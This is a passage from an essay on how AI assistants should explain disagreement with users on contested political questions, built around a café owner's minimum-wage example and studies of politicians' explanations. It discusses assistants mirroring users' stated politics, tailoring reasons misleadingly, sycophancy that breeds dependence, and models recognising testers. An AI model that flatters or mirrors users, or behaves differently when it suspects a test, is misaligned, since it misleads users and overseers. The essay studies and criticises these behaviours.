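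The form of the answer matters too. GPT was the most one-sided model in the Washington Post's test, but the GPT model in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of 107 Swedish election issues. The versions may have differed, and it is harder to present two sides in 30 words. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that wording, language and answer format all shifted eight models' positions on a popular political test. It also notes that a model that answered at random would score zero, the exact centre, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model is fair.

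If a model agrees with some groups less than others, that gap should also be compared with the gap among people. *DOCKET* (2026) compared what models say about proposed US regulations with comments from the public. The models agreed less with commenters from labour than with others. Randomly chosen commenters also agreed less with labour, 67% of the time compared with 75% for commenters overall. *DOCKET* concludes that the models were no more opposed to labour than other commenters were.

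Equal rates of disagreement across groups would be a bad target. If one group makes more factual mistakes on some subject, an honest assistant will correct it more often. And the easiest way to equalize the rates is to tell everyone what they want to hear. When the person asking said "As a conservative Republican" in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A café owner who mentions her politics may therefore hear little disagreement, while another with the same opinions who doesn't mention hers hears a lot. Averaging their conversations could make the assistant look fair when it is mirroring one owner and biased against the other's views.

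A threshold makes more sense as a trigger for an investigation. The developer could choose the questions in advance with help from people on both sides, and look for a cause whenever the gap between groups is clearly larger than it would be with well-informed human advisers. If the cause is factual errors, the developer can publish them, and if it is the model's values, the developer has to defend those values or change how the assistant answers. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would know when it owes people an explanation.

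### Who can see the pattern

Legislators usually vote in public, so a newspaper can list every time a member voted against her district's wishes. But the café owner sees only her own conversations with the assistant, so she doesn't know what it told the warehouse worker.

Her own record is too short to prove much. An assistant that had no leaning and took sides by tossing a coin would still disagree with about one user in eighteen on eight or more questions out of ten. This much disagreement would be even more common among real users, because political opinions cluster. A developer could easily distinguish bad luck from a leaning by comparing thousands of users.

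Users may not notice individual disagreements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models obscure their corrections with affirming phrases, in English and four other languages. Users can also miss an assistant's shift toward their own view. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When the chatbot shifted its opinion toward theirs without complimenting them, the shift was much less noticeable, and many of them found the chatbot more authentic. Asking users whether their assistant disagrees with them too much or too little would therefore be an unreliable way to detect a persistent pattern.

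Outside testers can pretend to be many different users, but models may treat them as testers. When asked to describe the person behind a typical survey question, the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. They said this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. What models say about themselves isn't always reliable, but a test written like a survey may not show what models tell a café owner. Testers who use the version sold to programmers, as in the election study, may also be testing something ordinary users never see.

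Only the developer, then, could compare what the AI tells real users of every kind, if its privacy rules allow it. But the developer also has the most to lose from the result. Pitkin's constituents, by contrast, don't have to rely on their representative for a record of her votes.

Memory across conversations would help with some of this. Without it, each disagreement looks to the assistant like the first. An assistant that remembers the past year could notice that it has disagreed with the café owner on nine subjects out of ten, tell her so and suggest a reason. She could also ask it for a list of the disagreements. But remembering only her conversations wouldn't reveal whether the assistant disagrees more with one group of users than another.

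Memory could also make mirroring worse. If one sentence about a person's politics can shift a model's answers as much as Törnberg and Schimmel found, a stored note that the café owner is conservative might shift every answer she gets from then on. The Washington Post turned personalization off for its test, so its results can't show whether this happens. It would be safer for the assistant to remember her worry about her two youngest employees and the arguments of hers it hasn't answered than to remember which party she votes for.

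## What counts as an explanation the user could accept

An assistant may have a good reason to disagree with the café owner about the minimum wage and still explain it badly. Pitkin requires a good explanation without saying who has to find it good. Many readers would add that it must be one the user could accept, but "could accept" might mean that she does accept it, that she would accept it given what she already believes, or that she couldn't reasonably reject it.

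Political philosophers mostly developed these ideas to decide when laws and moral rules are justified. The ideas need some adjusting to apply to an assistant's opinion, which the café owner is free to ignore.

### When the user does accept it

An explanation can convince the café owner without giving her a sound reason, so the easiest test, asking whether it convinced her, is unreliable. An assistant could pass by inventing a statistic or praising her business sense, and could fail despite giving a sound reason if she had already made up her mind.

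In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines explaining something as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding. Feeling that one understands isn't enough. Lazar gives the example of QAnon followers, who no doubt think they understand American politics but lack a justified understanding of it.

The café owner's reaction is still useful evidence. If she says the explanation makes no sense to her, the assistant may have skipped a step or used a term she doesn't know, and it should try again before concluding that she is stubborn.

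### When it follows from what the user believes

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes reasoning from conjecture, in which you start from what you believe are another person's basic religious or philosophical doctrines and try to show that they support a reasonable political view, despite what that person might think. For example, an atheist might argue to a Christian that, on the Christian's own beliefs, God limits what believers may force on others.

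An assistant that argues this way takes the café owner's values seriously, and it has good reason to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, virtually everyone who defends the idea of public reason assumes that people who reason normally under fairly good conditions will still disagree deeply, and that such disagreement doesn't simply come from irrationality, prejudice or self-interest.

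This kind of argument goes wrong when the user's beliefs are false. Suppose the café owner thinks the increase exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees, and it doesn't. The assistant could tell her that the increase would raise her bigger competitors' costs but not hers. She would accept this because it follows from what she believes, but the assistant would have tricked her. Or suppose she thinks the last increase closed a third of the town's cafés, when none closed. An honest assistant would have to tell her this is false, so its explanation couldn't follow from her current beliefs.

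A better test is what she would accept if the assistant corrected her factual mistakes and left her values alone, but some values are still a problem for it. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, discusses the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a moral rule is justified only if everyone has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule. Gaus judges this by each person's own standards, as long as other people can make sense of them. Scanlon points out that a single person who thinks some people don't deserve help could then block any duty to help them, and he asks what has happened to respect for those who need the help.

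An assistant's objection to paying immigrants less for the same work can likewise be a good one, even if nothing in the user's values supports it.

### When nobody could reasonably reject it

Scanlon's own test compares the reasons of everyone affected. In the version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a real or imagined agreement. He thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles, whether or not they recognize those reasons.

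To apply this to the minimum wage, we would compare the café owner's reasons for rejecting an increase with other people's reasons for wanting one. She might lose money or have to lay someone off. A dishwasher earning the current minimum might be unable to pay his rent. If his reason is much stronger than hers, she couldn't reasonably reject the increase, even if she never agrees.

An explanation could therefore pass this test and mean nothing to the person who asked for it. The assistant would also be the one weighing the reasons in this conversation, and its default position may already favour one side. Scanlon allows that some questions about reasons may have no definite answer. An assistant that told the café owner that no reasonable person could oppose the increase would be claiming far more than Scanlon's method supports.

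The test is more useful for deciding how assistants should behave when they disagree with users. Scanlon judges principles rather than single acts partly because small effects add up. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on pollution, where one act might shorten other people's lives by less than a minute but many acts together do real damage. Similarly, one slanted answer about the minimum wage does the café owner little harm, but a principle that let assistants slant their answers whenever they were confident would affect what she reads for years.

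Scanlon also thinks people have strong reason to want assurance about how others will treat them. The café owner can't check every answer, so she needs to be able to trust that the assistant isn't steering her. She and the warehouse worker could both reasonably reject a principle that permits one-sided explanations. They seem to have less reason to reject a principle that lets an assistant give its opinion on request, provided it also sets out the serious arguments against that opinion, since anyone who doesn't want to hear it needn't ask.

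### Reasons the user can understand and check

Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, want citizens and their representatives to justify decisions to one another with reasons that are "mutually acceptable and generally accessible". Acceptable reasons appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation can't reasonably reject, an idea close to Scanlon's. The people a reason is meant for must also be able to understand its essential content, so an appeal to divine revelation alone isn't enough.

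Citizens often have to rely on experts, and Gutmann and Thompson accept this on two conditions. The experts must describe the basis for their conclusions in a way citizens can understand, and citizens need an independent reason to trust them, such as a good track record or scrutiny by other experts.

An assistant that tells the café owner "research shows you're wrong" meets neither condition. It could meet the first by telling her what the researchers compared. The second is harder to meet on a contested question, because nobody can build a record of being right about how many lost jobs are too many.

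Gutmann and Thompson also recommend an "economy of moral disagreement", which means justifying a position in a way that minimizes differences with opponents. The café owner shouldn't come away thinking the assistant also dismisses her worry about her staff. The assistant can also respect the part of her view it disagrees with. Florida International University's *A Quick Introduction to "Deliberative Democracy"* quotes Gutmann and Thompson as saying that citizens can find a moderate pro-life position worthy of moral respect while thinking it mistaken.

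Rawls sets a similar standard, which he calls the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept those terms. Understanding the reasons for the terms is not enough. Michael Servetus could understand John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn him at the stake, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept them.

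Rawls applies his standard of public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and explicitly excludes the media and the rest of civil society. A user who tells an assistant that she opposes a law on religious grounds therefore doesn't violate the standard, and the assistant should not ask her for a secular reason instead.

Rawls describes public justification as "argument addressed to others", which must start from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks the listener could reasonably accept. An assistant that follows this standard can't use a premise just because it will persuade the café owner, or rely on its own premises without considering whether she has any reason to share them.

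A reason for disagreeing that the user "could accept" is best understood as one she could come to share without giving up her basic values or believing anything false. If there is no such reason, the assistant can still give its own, as long as it tells her that the reason depends on a value she may not hold.

### Giving the user a chance to answer

Even a well-chosen reason may rest on a mistake about the user. Mansbridge (2017), in *Listening to One's Constituents?*, describes a representative who listens, hears, changes course or says why not, and then listens again. She calls this "recursive communication". In an interview, Democratic Audit's *Lend us your ears* (2017), she argues that what we call two-way communication is usually two separate one-way communications. For example, a fisherman might write to his member of Parliament about a broken harbour wall and get a leaflet about the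 member's fisheries policy.

An assistant does much the same if it repeats its point about wages after the café owner says her rent has just gone up. Few legislators have time for several exchanges with every constituent, but an assistant can continue with anyone who wants to.

A user must be able to reject the assistant's explanation as well as answer it. According to Dovi's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representatives must act in ways that protect constituents' capacity to authorize them and hold them accountable. Constituents could hardly do either if they couldn't reject what a representative claims on their behalf. The café owner should therefore be able to tell the assistant that it is wrong about what would be good for her. If she then asks for help with a letter opposing the increase, it should help her write a good one.

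Lazar gives another reason to care whether people understand. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A café owner who adopts a sound opinion only because an assistant holds it is in a similar position.

Lazar also considers an objection from medicine, that most people would prefer a treatment proven more effective to one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can measure how well a treatment works, and that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors. No trial can settle a question of values, so the café owner needs to see the assistant's reasons.

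Lazar's main argument is that those who use computer systems to govern people must be able to explain their decisions to the political community, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. An assistant doesn't govern the café owner by giving her one opinion about the minimum wage. But Lazar points out that small effects on individuals can add up to a great deal of power, and a developer decides how its assistant handles contested questions for everyone who uses it. If that counts as governing, the developer owes the public a general account of those decisions. The assistant's explanation to the café owner is separate and can be much more specific to her.

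### What an explanation should contain

When an assistant disagrees with a user on a contested question, it should tell her:

1. which part of her claim it disputes
2. whether that part concerns a fact or a value
3. a reason that bears on something she has said she cares about
4. how confident it is
5. what would change its answer
6. how a well-informed person could still disagree, so that she can decide for herself

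The first item keeps the disagreement no larger than it has to be. The second shows her what kind of answer would be relevant, because a payroll record can settle a factual dispute but not a dispute about values. The fifth is easy to leave out, but it lets her see which objections are worth making, so she can avoid spending ten minutes on one that won't matter.

Suppose the café owner has mentioned that her two youngest employees each work 20 hours a week at minimum wage, and that the café makes about 1,000 sales a week. She then writes, "They want to raise the minimum wage by a dollar an hour. That's a mistake. I'd have to let my two youngest go, and every café in town would do the same. Do you agree?" The assistant leans toward supporting the increase.

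A poor reply would be, "No. Research shows that moderate increases don't cost jobs, and anyone who works full time deserves to earn enough to live on. Small businesses usually find a way to adapt."

A middling reply would be, "I understand why you're worried about your two youngest employees. This is a difficult issue. Supporters say an increase helps low-paid workers, while opponents say it costs jobs. I lean slightly toward the increase because it would help people who are struggling, but many thoughtful people disagree."

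A good reply would be, "I lean the other way, though I see why you want to keep those two. They work 40 hours a week between them, so the increase would cost you about 40 dollars a week before payroll taxes, or 4 cents a sale. I doubt that would force you to let them go, but I don't know your margins. Would your other staff expect a raise too? If so, the cost could be several times higher, and I'd take your worry much more seriously. I'm less sure about the rest of the town, because economists disagree about how many jobs increases like this cost. People can also disagree about how many lost jobs would be too many, even if they agree on the numbers. I'd accept a few to raise pay for the lowest-paid workers, who have the least to fall back on. Someone who thinks a first job matters more than a better wage could reasonably oppose the increase."

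| | Poor reply | Middling reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in dispute | Her whole opinion | Unclear | Whether she would have to let the two go, and how many lost jobs are too many |
| Fact or value | Mixes a claim about jobs with one about what workers deserve | Mentions disagreement but not what kind | Treats costs and jobs as facts, and the trade-off as a value |
| Reason in her terms | About full-time workers, though her two are part-time | Sympathizes with her, then gives a reason about other people | Uses her payroll and her wish to keep the two |
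| Confidence | Presents disputed research as settled | "Slightly", about everything at once | Doubtful about her café's job losses, less sure about the town |
| What would change the answer | Nothing mentioned | Nothing mentioned | Raises for her other staff |
| Room to decide | Brushes off her objection in advance | Leaves the choice to her but gives her little to go on | Explains how someone could reasonably oppose the increase |

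The middling reply is polite, fairly balanced and honest about its leaning, so many people would be happy with it. But the assistant could send it to almost anyone who opposed an increase, changing only the words about the two employees. The café owner couldn't show that any of it was wrong, because none of it depends on anything she knows.

The good reply is too long for a user who asked for one line. The assistant could shorten it to "I lean the other way, because by my arithmetic it would cost you about 4 cents a sale, unless your other staff want raises too." This leaves out the question of values, which the assistant should raise if the conversation continues.

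The good reply could also turn out to be wrong about her café. Suppose the owner answers that her three other employees, who each work 35 hours a week, would expect the same raise. That adds 105 hours, so the weekly cost rises from 40 to 145 dollars, or about 15 cents a sale. The assistant should then say that her worry about the two jobs is much better founded than it thought. It might still lean toward the increase for the town as a whole, but it can no longer use the 4 cents as a reason. This is Mansbridge's second round of listening, and the assistant reaches it only because it told her what would change its answer.

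### Choosing a reason to suit the listener

The good reply starts with the café owner's payroll because she cares about it. If the warehouse worker asked about the same increase, the assistant might start with how much an extra dollar an hour would help with his rent. Giving different people different reasons can look like mirroring, and sometimes it is.

A doctor might tell a singer that smoking will ruin her voice, and tell a new father that it is bad for his baby. The doctor is sincere with both, because she believes both statements, both are true, and each patient hears the one that matters most to them. An assistant does the same when it picks a reason from the user's own situation.

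Suppose the café owner says she is a conservative, and the assistant tells her that a higher minimum wage rewards hard work and might reduce spending on welfare. It tells a progressive that the increase takes power away from bosses. The assistant supports the increase in both conversations, but it chooses its reasons by guessing what people with each label like to hear. A test that compares only its conclusions would miss this mirroring, which is harder to notice in reasons than in conclusions and may be more persuasive there. Politicians can do this too, as when US senators give different explanations of the same vote to constituents on different sides.

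The payroll argument differs from the welfare argument partly because it uses facts the café owner supplied. The welfare argument relies on a stereotype about conservatives, and she may not care about welfare spending at all. An assistant should therefore start from what users have said they care about, and ask if it doesn't know.

The explanation must also include the assistant's main reason for its position. Suppose the assistant favours the increase mainly because low-paid workers have little bargaining power. If it tells the café owner only that better pay would stop her staff from leaving, it has given her a minor reason and withheld the main one. She might decide that her staff never leave anyway and reject the argument without learning the main reason. The assistant may still begin with the reason that is easiest for her to follow.

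### Testing whether a reason is sincere

Rawls accepts arguments from premises the speaker doesn't share, but only if the speaker is sincere, explains openly what they are doing, and says that they don't assert those premises themselves. An assistant could tell the café owner, "I don't give as much weight to cutting public spending as you do. But since it matters to you, it's worth checking whether higher wages would mean fewer workers here need benefits."

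The legal scholar Schwartzman defends this kind of reasoning against three objections, about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the reasoner's epistemic authority. Disclosure answers the first fairly well. The other two are more serious for an assistant than for a neighbour. A model may have read more Catholic theology than most Catholics, but it has no standing to tell a Catholic what her faith requires. And if it finds that every tradition it considers supports its own default position, we should suspect that it is reinterpreting other people's beliefs to fit that position. It would do better to say how it understands a teaching, mention that believers read it differently, and ask the user what she thinks.

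Disclosure doesn't justify using every premise. Suppose a user dislikes immigrants, and the assistant could win his support for a policy that raises wages by telling him that employers would then hire fewer immigrants. Even if it disclosed that it didn't share his dislike, it would be treating that dislike as a reason for the policy. Scanlon's objection to dismissing some people's needs as undeserving applies here. An assistant shouldn't rely on a premise that people could reasonably reject because it implies they are worth less than others.

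We ask about a person's motives to find out whether they are sincere. *Motive Matters* describes someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people. Reasonable people can oppose affirmative action, but he isn't reasoning in the way Rawls had in mind, because without that dislike he would oppose it less or not at all.

It is less clear what would count as an AI model's real motive. A model can justify an answer with reasons that played no part in producing it. Lazar discusses a similar worry about people, that their explanations are often rationalizations made up afterwards. He replies that institutions can still show which evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without anyone looking into an official's mind. Testers can likewise examine how an assistant applies the reasons it gives.

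One way to test an assistant's explanation is to rebut one of its reasons. Suppose the assistant tells the café owner that the increase would stop her staff from leaving, and a tester playing her replies that nobody has left in six years. If the assistant was relying on that reason, it should become at least a little less confident. If it keeps offering new reasons with its confidence unchanged, its view probably didn't depend on them. The test isn't perfect, because someone with five good reasons can lose one and sensibly keep the same conclusion. But it is suspicious if the assistant keeps its conclusion after losing all five.

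Testers can also apply the assistant's reason to a case where it favors the other side. Suppose the assistant tells the café owner that her city should be free to set its own minimum wage because local people know local conditions best. The tester then asks about a city that wants a lower minimum than the rest of the state. If the assistant no longer gives weight to local knowledge, it was using that reason only because it supported a higher minimum.

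### Comparing what different users hear

The reasons an assistant gives to different people also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the café owner asks who will pay for the higher wages, and the assistant reassures her that her customers will, through higher prices. One of those customers, a pensioner, asks the same question, and the assistant reassures him that café owners will pay out of their profits. Either the customers or the owner might pay all of the extra 40 dollars a week, or they might share it, but the assistant can't honestly tell each of them that the other will pay all of it.

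Explanations can be consistent and still mislead. The assistant might tell the café owner only that she can raise her prices, and tell the pensioner only that the staff will be better off. Both statements could be true, but the owner hasn't heard that she might lose some customers, and the pensioner hasn't heard that he might pay more for his coffee. Tailoring should make people more likely to hear how they could lose out, because that is what they most need to weigh.

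Lazar suggests checking whether a system treats like cases alike by changing one detail and comparing the responses, as in the test already described for detecting mirroring in an assistant's conclusions. The same comparison can test the assistant's reasons. If a tester changes only the café owner's politics, the assistant should give the same main reason, mention the same drawbacks and report the same confidence. It can use different examples or address different worries if the owners have raised different ones.

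A simple check is to imagine the café owner and the warehouse worker comparing their conversations. They should be able to see why one started with payroll and the other with rent. The assistant has failed them both if they find that it told one of them something it denied to the other, or that it hid its main reason from one of them.

Sometimes the assistant has no reason that starts from anything the user believes, as when the café owner objects in principle to the government setting wages. Rawls uses the term "declaration" for speech in which people set out their own doctrine without expecting others to share it. He meant it to reassure fellow citizens that people with different doctrines can support the same fair political system, but the assistant can use it too. It can state its own starting point, about workers who can't afford to turn down a bad wage, and add, "I don't think anything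 you've told me commits you to that." She then knows what she would have to believe to agree with the assistant.

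## What experiments show about explaining a disagreement

Users can accept bad explanations and reject good ones, so it matters how often they do each. Political scientists have run several experiments on how people react when politicians explain unwelcome decisions. There are fewer such experiments on AI systems, and most test something slightly different.

### An unwelcome decision in Sweden

Esaiasson and colleagues, who divided responsiveness into listening, explaining and adapting, asked the 975 participants in their Swedish experiment to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for foreigners to stay in Sweden permanently. Participants said whether they liked the proposal and whether they thought most citizens did, and then read one of six endings. The politicians either went ahead with the proposal or dropped it, after no real public debate, after closely following a lively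 debate, or after both following the debate and explaining their thinking.

Participants then gave three ratings from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points each factor added, and an asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant got the decision he or she wanted | +3.1 | +5.2 | +3.3 |
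| Politicians listened | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Politicians listened and explained | +1.0 | +0.3* | +1.3 |
| Politicians followed the majority | −0.1* | −0.2* | +0.2* |

Following the majority made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for what participants personally wanted. Listening helped, though much less than getting one's way. Explaining as well as listening made little further difference, and the experiment did not test politicians who explained without listening, so it is better evidence for listening than for explaining.

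Participants in this experiment also never saw the politicians' reasons. They read one sentence saying that the politicians had explained why they held their views. An assistant would do something similar if it told the café owner "I've thought carefully about this and have my reasons" without giving those reasons.

Participants who didn't get the decision they wanted also rated the politicians 1.2 points less responsive than participants who did, even when both groups had read the same account of what the politicians did.

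The same thing happened in a real dispute over a wealthy Swedish suburb's plan to reorganize its schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. Parents protested for months, and the council settled on a compromise that involved fewer schools. Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 214 of the protesting parents before and after the decision. Beforehand, 95% viewed the plan negatively, and afterwards 53% were still unhappy. The satisfied parents rated the politicians 1.7 points more responsive than the unhappy ones did, after accounting for their earlier ratings, although both groups had watched the same politicians go through the same process. The survey measured satisfaction with the compromise and perceived responsiveness at the same time, so some parents may have disliked the compromise because they felt ignored.

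If the café owner complains that the assistant didn't listen to her, she may therefore be reacting only to its disagreement. A developer would have to read the conversation to find out whether the assistant listened. Esaiasson and colleagues add that a fair process may matter less to people with strong moral convictions about an issue, and many contested questions involve such convictions.

### Senators who tailored their letters

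In *Explaining Explanations*, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) used explanations that real politicians had written. In 2007, while the US Senate was considering an immigration reform, they arranged for each of the 100 senators to get two letters from constituents, one supporting the reform and one opposing it.

Senators were as likely to answer constituents who disagreed with them as those who agreed, and as likely to say how they had voted. But most adjusted the rest of the letter to the reader. For example, a senator who had voted to advance the reform might tell an opponent of it about her support for more spending on border security, while one who had voted against advancing it might tell a supporter about his efforts to reunite families and admit more skilled workers.

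In a second experiment, members of the public read examples of these letters. They were more likely to support a senator who tailored the letter than one who only explained the vote, and tailoring worked especially well on people who disagreed with the vote.

Tailoring also misled people. According to a Stanford business school article about one of the researchers (Chipman, 2015, *Neil Malhotra*), nearly everyone who read an untailored letter could say how the senator had voted. Tailoring cut that share nearly in half, even though every letter stated the vote.

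Some of the extra support therefore probably came from readers who thought the senator had voted the way they wanted. These readers didn't know there was a disagreement, so they hadn't accepted an explanation for it. A letter that leaves its reader with the wrong idea of the senator's position can't meet Pitkin's standard.

An assistant could easily do the same to the café owner. Suppose it replies, "Small businesses like yours pay too much in payroll tax and fill in too many forms, and I'd like to see both cut. I lean toward the increase, but owners need far more help than they get." Every sentence might be sincere, and she might still remember the assistant as agreeing with her. A developer could check for this by asking users, a few minutes after a conversation, what the assistant's opinion was.

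Tailoring may work less well on other issues. In *Costly Values*, Peterson and Simonovits (2017) tested evidence-based and values-based justifications for a politician's position on taxes. Both gave the politician only limited room to take an unpopular position.

### Letters with and without arguments

*The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) came closer to comparing explained with unexplained disagreement. Eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest let Broockman and Butler randomize the contents of official letters to constituents. The researchers had already surveyed the constituents by telephone, so they knew which ones disagreed with their legislator and on which issues.

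In the first study, one legislator sent letters to about half of 1,146 voters about issues on which they didn't share his view. When interviewers called back, the voters he had written to were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him than the others.

In the second study, seven legislators each sent three kinds of letter. The first described the legislator and some local achievements without taking a position on anything controversial. The second added a position with hardly any justification. For example, one legislator wrote that a state-run retirement plan for all workers would have a positive effect on many residents and their families. The third justified the same position more fully. In the retirement example, it argued that the state's pension fund for government employees was solvent, that other states had copied it, and that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement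 savings. The letters covered 17 issues, and the most common was raising the minimum wage to $10.10.

The researchers scored each voter's opinion as 0 for disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 for being unsure and 1 for agreeing. The letter with hardly any justification moved opinion toward the legislator by 0.04. The letter with proper arguments moved it by 0.02, which was not significantly different from 0.04 or from zero. Voters who had disagreed with the legislator's position thought no worse of the legislator after reading about it, whichever letter they got.

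Broockman and Butler suggest that citizens often defer to politicians' judgment without needing reasons. If so, a representative could ignore Pitkin's demand for an explanation and lose nothing.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, because many voters barely noticed the letters. A letter that stated a position made voters only 11 to 14 points more likely to identify that position correctly. Broockman and Butler can rule out an average fall in approval larger than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But suppose only 12% of voters learned the position from the letter, and only they reacted. Their approval could then have fallen by as much as

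0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25

or a quarter of the whole scale, without the study detecting it. Most voters also hadn't heard of their state legislator before, so they had little approval to withdraw.

The letter's arguments couldn't persuade voters who hardly read it. The café owner asked the assistant a question and is waiting for the answer, so she is more likely to notice whether it contains a reason. Every legislator also gave some justification, since even the shorter letter said that the policy would help people. The experiment therefore compares thin explanations with full ones.

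### When someone questions the motive

Politicians' opponents usually have their own explanations. *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (Robison 2022) reports three survey experiments on what happens when opponents offer those explanations.

In the first experiment, 1,816 Americans read about a state legislator who had voted to cut school funding in his or her own district. Some read no explanation. Others read the legislator's justification, that the change would distribute money more fairly across the state, and a third group read both this justification and a claim that the legislator's campaign donors would profit from the vote. The second experiment was similar but used a vote that raised electricity prices. The third used two real senators who had changed their minds, Kirsten Gillibrand on gun control and Bob Corker on tax cuts.

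The justification improved people's ratings of the politician in two of the four cases, the school cuts and Gillibrand's change of mind. It made no overall difference to ratings of the legislator who had raised electricity prices, perhaps because the cost to voters was obvious. Corker's justification pleased one party's supporters and annoyed the other's, so the effects cancelled out.

Questioning the politician's motives lowered ratings in all four cases, compared with the justification alone. In three of them, people rated the politician lower than if they had read no explanation from anyone. Non-partisan experts lowered ratings the most in the first two experiments, but even a political rival, whom people trusted less, could cancel the benefit of the justification. Ratings also fell among supporters of the politician's own party.

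Questioning a speaker's motives doesn't make their explanation worse. If a legislator says new electricity rates will save customers money in the long run, who donated to the legislator's campaign doesn't affect whether they will. People can therefore reject a good explanation because they distrust the speaker, though their distrust may be reasonable, since they often can't check the explanation themselves.

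People can find an AI model less persuasive when they suspect it of political bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) studied people who discussed a misconception with a language model after some of them had been led to suspect such bias. The stronger of two treatments reduced how persuasive they found the model by 0.31 standard deviations, their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20, and their general trust in chatbots by 0.10.

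The café owner may well have read that chatbots lean left, and the measurements described earlier show that many do. She therefore has some reason to suspect an assistant that favours a higher minimum wage. Telling her it has no political opinions wouldn't remove that suspicion and might not be true. The assistant would do better to rely on reasons that don't require her to trust it, such as arithmetic about her own payroll.

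### Why acceptance is weak evidence

These results seem to conflict. Listening and explaining made Swedes more willing to accept a decision, but full arguments in the Midwestern letters had no more effect than thin ones. Justifications helped only some of the politicians in Robison's research.

Differences in what the studies compared explain much of the conflict between them. The Swedes who read about an explanation also read that politicians listened, while the comparison group read that there was no real debate. Another study compared senators who tailored their letters with senators who explained themselves plainly. Broockman and Butler compared long justifications with short ones, and only Robison compared a justification with none. The studies also measured different reactions. People can accept a decision without liking the politician who made it, and they can like a politician they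 disagree with.

Attention also matters, because Robison's participants were taking a survey about a politician and so were more likely to read the justification than people who found a letter among their bills. His politicians had also done something that plainly hurt voters, whereas many of the positions in the letters would have done the reader little or no harm.

Together, the studies cast doubt on using acceptance to test an explanation's quality. People were persuaded by positions stated with almost no reasons, and by letters that left many readers wrong about the senator's vote. People who lost doubted that anyone had listened to them, and an attack on a politician's motives could make a justification fail even though its quality had not changed.

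Acceptance is evidence that an explanation was good only to the extent that people accept good explanations more often than bad ones. Suppose half of an assistant's explanations are good, and users accept 70% of the good ones and 65% of the bad ones. If the café owner accepts an explanation, the probability that it was good is

(0.70 × 0.5) / (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

which is hardly better than the 50% the developer started with. If misleading explanations won more acceptance than honest ones, as the tailored letters suggest they can, her acceptance would be a reason to think the explanation was bad.

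### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

Developers often rely on users' ratings, so it matters how disagreement affects those ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three proposals with a chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Everyone used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but its instructions varied. An "objective" version judged users' claims on their merits, pointed out weak reasoning and kept its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. Two other versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

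Users rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version was right most often, at 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

The objective version was told to point out problems in users' reasoning, so it presumably gave reasons for much of its disagreement, but its ratings still suffered. Because it was also told to avoid unnecessary validation, the study can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or missed the warmth. The good reply to the café owner in the previous section might have done better, because it acknowledges her worry about her two employees while disagreeing with her.

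Two other results are more encouraging. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the baseline, though the baseline already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. People who talked to the objective version were more likely than baseline users to become less confident in their opinions, but not significantly more likely to change them. On a contested question, a good explanation perhaps should make people a little less confident. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

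Agreement, by contrast, makes people want to come back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people rated their likelihood of using a model again for similar questions 13% higher after a sycophantic model than after a less sycophantic one, whether the conversation was imagined or real. According to Naveed and Fain, who describe this research, the sycophantic model also made people in conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They add that sycophantic political conversations made people more certain of their attitudes in the experiment by Rathje and others described earlier.

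A model can have some of this effect without special instructions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. The confidence of those who used an ordinary GPT model rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. Another group saw random examples that fit the true rule, including some that contradicted what they expected. An agreeable assistant can withhold such examples, as in the simulated conversations described earlier.

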